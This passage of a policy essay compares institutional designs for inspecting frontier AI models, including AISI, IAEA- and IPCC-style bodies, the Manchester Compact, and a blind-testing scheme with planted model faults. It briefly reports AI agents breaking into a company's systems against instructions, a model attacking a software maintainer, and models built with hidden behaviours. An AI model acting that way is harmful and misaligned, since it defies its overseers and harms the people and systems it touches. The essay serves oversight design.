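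In November, a committee of MPs examined the gap between these positions. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI's work but stresses that AISI "is not a regulator". The MPs found that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. Their list of ten gaps in British law includes the lack of statutory access to models and of independent verification of safety claims. They also insist that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks to accept.

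The dispute would be easier to settle if Parliament gave AISI a right of access and left decisions about release to ministers or a separate regulator. AISI would then be better equipped to inspect, without having to defend a licensing decision each time it published research. Compulsory cooperation would make access reliable, but it might still make companies more guarded.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest another arrangement, in which AISI would help set the requirements for firms that test AI for the government, and the UK Accreditation Service could certify the firms that met them. AISI would then move some way from judging models towards judging the firms that test them. The arrangement would also involve private certifiers, and the PIP breast implant case showed how a paid certifier can follow the rules as it understands them and still miss a fraud. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather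 AISI didn't become a research funder, although with its 60 projects it arguably already is one.

### Proposals for an IAEA or an IPCC for AI

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence projects, which could inspect systems, require audits and test for compliance with safety standards. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, also supported such an agency. OpenAI's leaders described inspection but largely assumed the standards would exist, and nobody yet knows what standards for alignment should contain.

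Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a commentary for the British institute Chatham House, object that nuclear technology and AI are too different. A nuclear weapon requires special materials that leave measurable traces, so inspectors can expose secret work and governments can control access to the materials. AI is mostly software, which people can copy and put to almost any use. Afina and Lewis in effect propose two institutions, a product regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, with audits and staged launches, and a separate international agency inspired by the IPCC.

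Part of their case is now outdated. They wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, and that many of the concerns were hypothetical. AI agents have since broken into a real company's systems. The break-in was not a catastrophe, but it means that agents acting against instructions are no longer hypothetical.

The point about materials also applies more to some inspections than to others. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that AI depends on specialised chips with a narrow supply chain. If governments let them in, inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Checking what the chips were doing would be harder, because a developer might spread one training run across many small sites. To test a model, inspectors must also have the right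 model, both sides must trust the security of the test, and the test must work. Scher and Thiergart warn that even if the first two conditions are met, many important properties may remain impossible to verify because the science of evaluation is so young. An agency like the IAEA therefore looks feasible for chips, but not for alignment until the tests improve.

The IPCC model has critics too. After the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* argued that the climate panel has been a bad example. The institute, an American think tank that opposes most regulation, repeats complaints that the IPCC suffers from groupthink, exaggerates risks, and lets governments fill its author teams with like-minded scientists. It also fears that an AI panel could move from summarising research to approving models before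 they reach the market.

The worry about groupthink is partly justified in a field where the same few people sit on several panels. Recording dissent and changing the membership would reduce the risk. The worry about approval powers is an argument for having separate institutions give the two verdicts, and a founding rule that the panel may never approve or ban a product would largely address it.

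Pouget and colleagues accept the IPCC as a model but think no single body can do everything a good assessment requires. Including every country makes a report slower, and letting governments help draft it wins their support but may water it down. They recommend a broad UN report, which governments would help shape over several years, and a separate annual report on advanced AI by independent scientists. The two teams would share advisers and hold joint events, but neither would wait for the other.

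The UN instead created a panel that reports every year and is meant to be free of government influence, so it resembles the second of these reports more than the first. AI therefore has two fast scientific reviews, the UN panel's and Bengio's, but none that governments approve line by line. Oweke warns that scientists who are cut off from governments may produce findings that governments ignore. He also notes that the panel's short thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and that the resolution creating it left its rules of procedure vague. An advisory body can manage these problems, but they would be serious for a body whose verdict could stop a company from selling a product.

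### The Manchester Compact

The newest proposal comes from Britain, which will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Burnham called for an agreement called the "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: people should be able to make AI do what they want and step in when it goes wrong; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks; and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

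The independent checks would mostly produce verdicts on developers. The announcement doesn't specify who the experts would be, what they could see or who would pay them. The guardrail about making AI do what people want is much harder to check. AISI had told Burnham a day earlier that nobody knows how to ensure it. A government could sign the compact in good faith and still be unable to show that it was meeting that guardrail.

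AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December. Burnham has also offered AISI's help to other countries and its independent evaluations to companies. AISI would then both write the standards and test models against them, so another body ought to check whether the standards are any good.

A new world inspectorate looks politically unlikely soon, and cooperation among existing national institutes is more plausible. In September all the G20 members backed an American approach that favours existing regulators over new AI watchdogs (TechRepublic, *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*, 2026), including China and Russia (The Star, *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, 2026). The EU has backed a proposal by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries have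 signed (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026). The United States opposes international regulation of this kind.

### A divided arrangement

In nuclear policy, separate institutions already do the two jobs. The IAEA inspects, while UNSCEAR, a UN scientific committee, reviews research on the effects of radiation. Pouget and colleagues explain that governments give UNSCEAR data and comment on its drafts but don't approve them. They doubt the model would suit AI as well, partly because radiation science is more settled.

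An AI version could work like this:

1. National inspectors examine models and record the results in a common format, including failed tests and false alarms.
2. A trusted intermediary removes the names of companies and models, pools the results and sends them to the review panel. Pouget and colleagues propose intermediaries of this kind for companies' own data.
3. A few panel members with no ties to developers compare a random sample of the pooled results with the original files. The panel publishes its findings and marks those that outsiders can't check.
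4. A laboratory working for the panel sends inspectors a mixture of harmless models and models with planted faults, without telling them which are which. Outside bodies check medical laboratories in much the same way, with samples whose contents they already know.
5. Inspectors issue certificates only with methods that have passed, and only for the kinds of model on which they passed.

The fourth step gives inspectors the detection rate they can't learn from their own records. By the formula for a clean record, they would have to catch 29 planted faults in a row to show that they miss fewer than 10%. That is feasible, since AuditBench includes 56 models built with hidden behaviours. However, faults that arise by accident may be harder to find than planted ones.

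Anonymity would fail first. NASA's confidential reporting scheme for American aviation can hide a pilot's identity among thousands of others, but frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and a finding about "a model that attacked a software maintainer" would identify the company to anyone who reads the news. The intermediary could hold back any finding until it applied to three companies, but then the panel wouldn't hear about a dangerous new fault at the first company until two more had it.

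Removing names can also distort the statistics. Suppose three agencies all test the same faulty model, and each also tests a sound model that the others don't. The panel receives six reports, three of them bad, and might conclude that half of the models are faulty, when only one of the four is. Giving each model a code number would prevent this mistake, but it would also make the model easier to identify, because a reader could combine everything the agencies had reported about it.

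Inspectors' work would vary as well. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* considers a system in which national bodies assess AI risks and report to the UN panel, much as countries already report on epidemics. It predicts uneven quality, gaps and late reports, and concludes that the system would need strong central oversight. In AI, some gaps would be deliberate, because an inspector who gets access by agreement can pass on only what the agreement allows, and a government might keep its worst findings for its own security agencies.

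The separation could also be purely formal. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs the EU's scientific panel, co-wrote the Carnegie paper on how to organise such panels. That is not improper, but reviewers in a field this small will often have to assess methods that they or their former colleagues invented. Longer gaps between jobs would help, but would leave some good people idle.

The hardest case would come if the panel found that a widely used test missed most planted faults. Every certificate based on that test would be in doubt. An agency would be reluctant to withdraw dozens of them at once, and a panel without legal powers couldn't force it to. So the rules would have to make those certificates lapse after a short period for retesting, and developers with products on sale would probably fight that rule hard.
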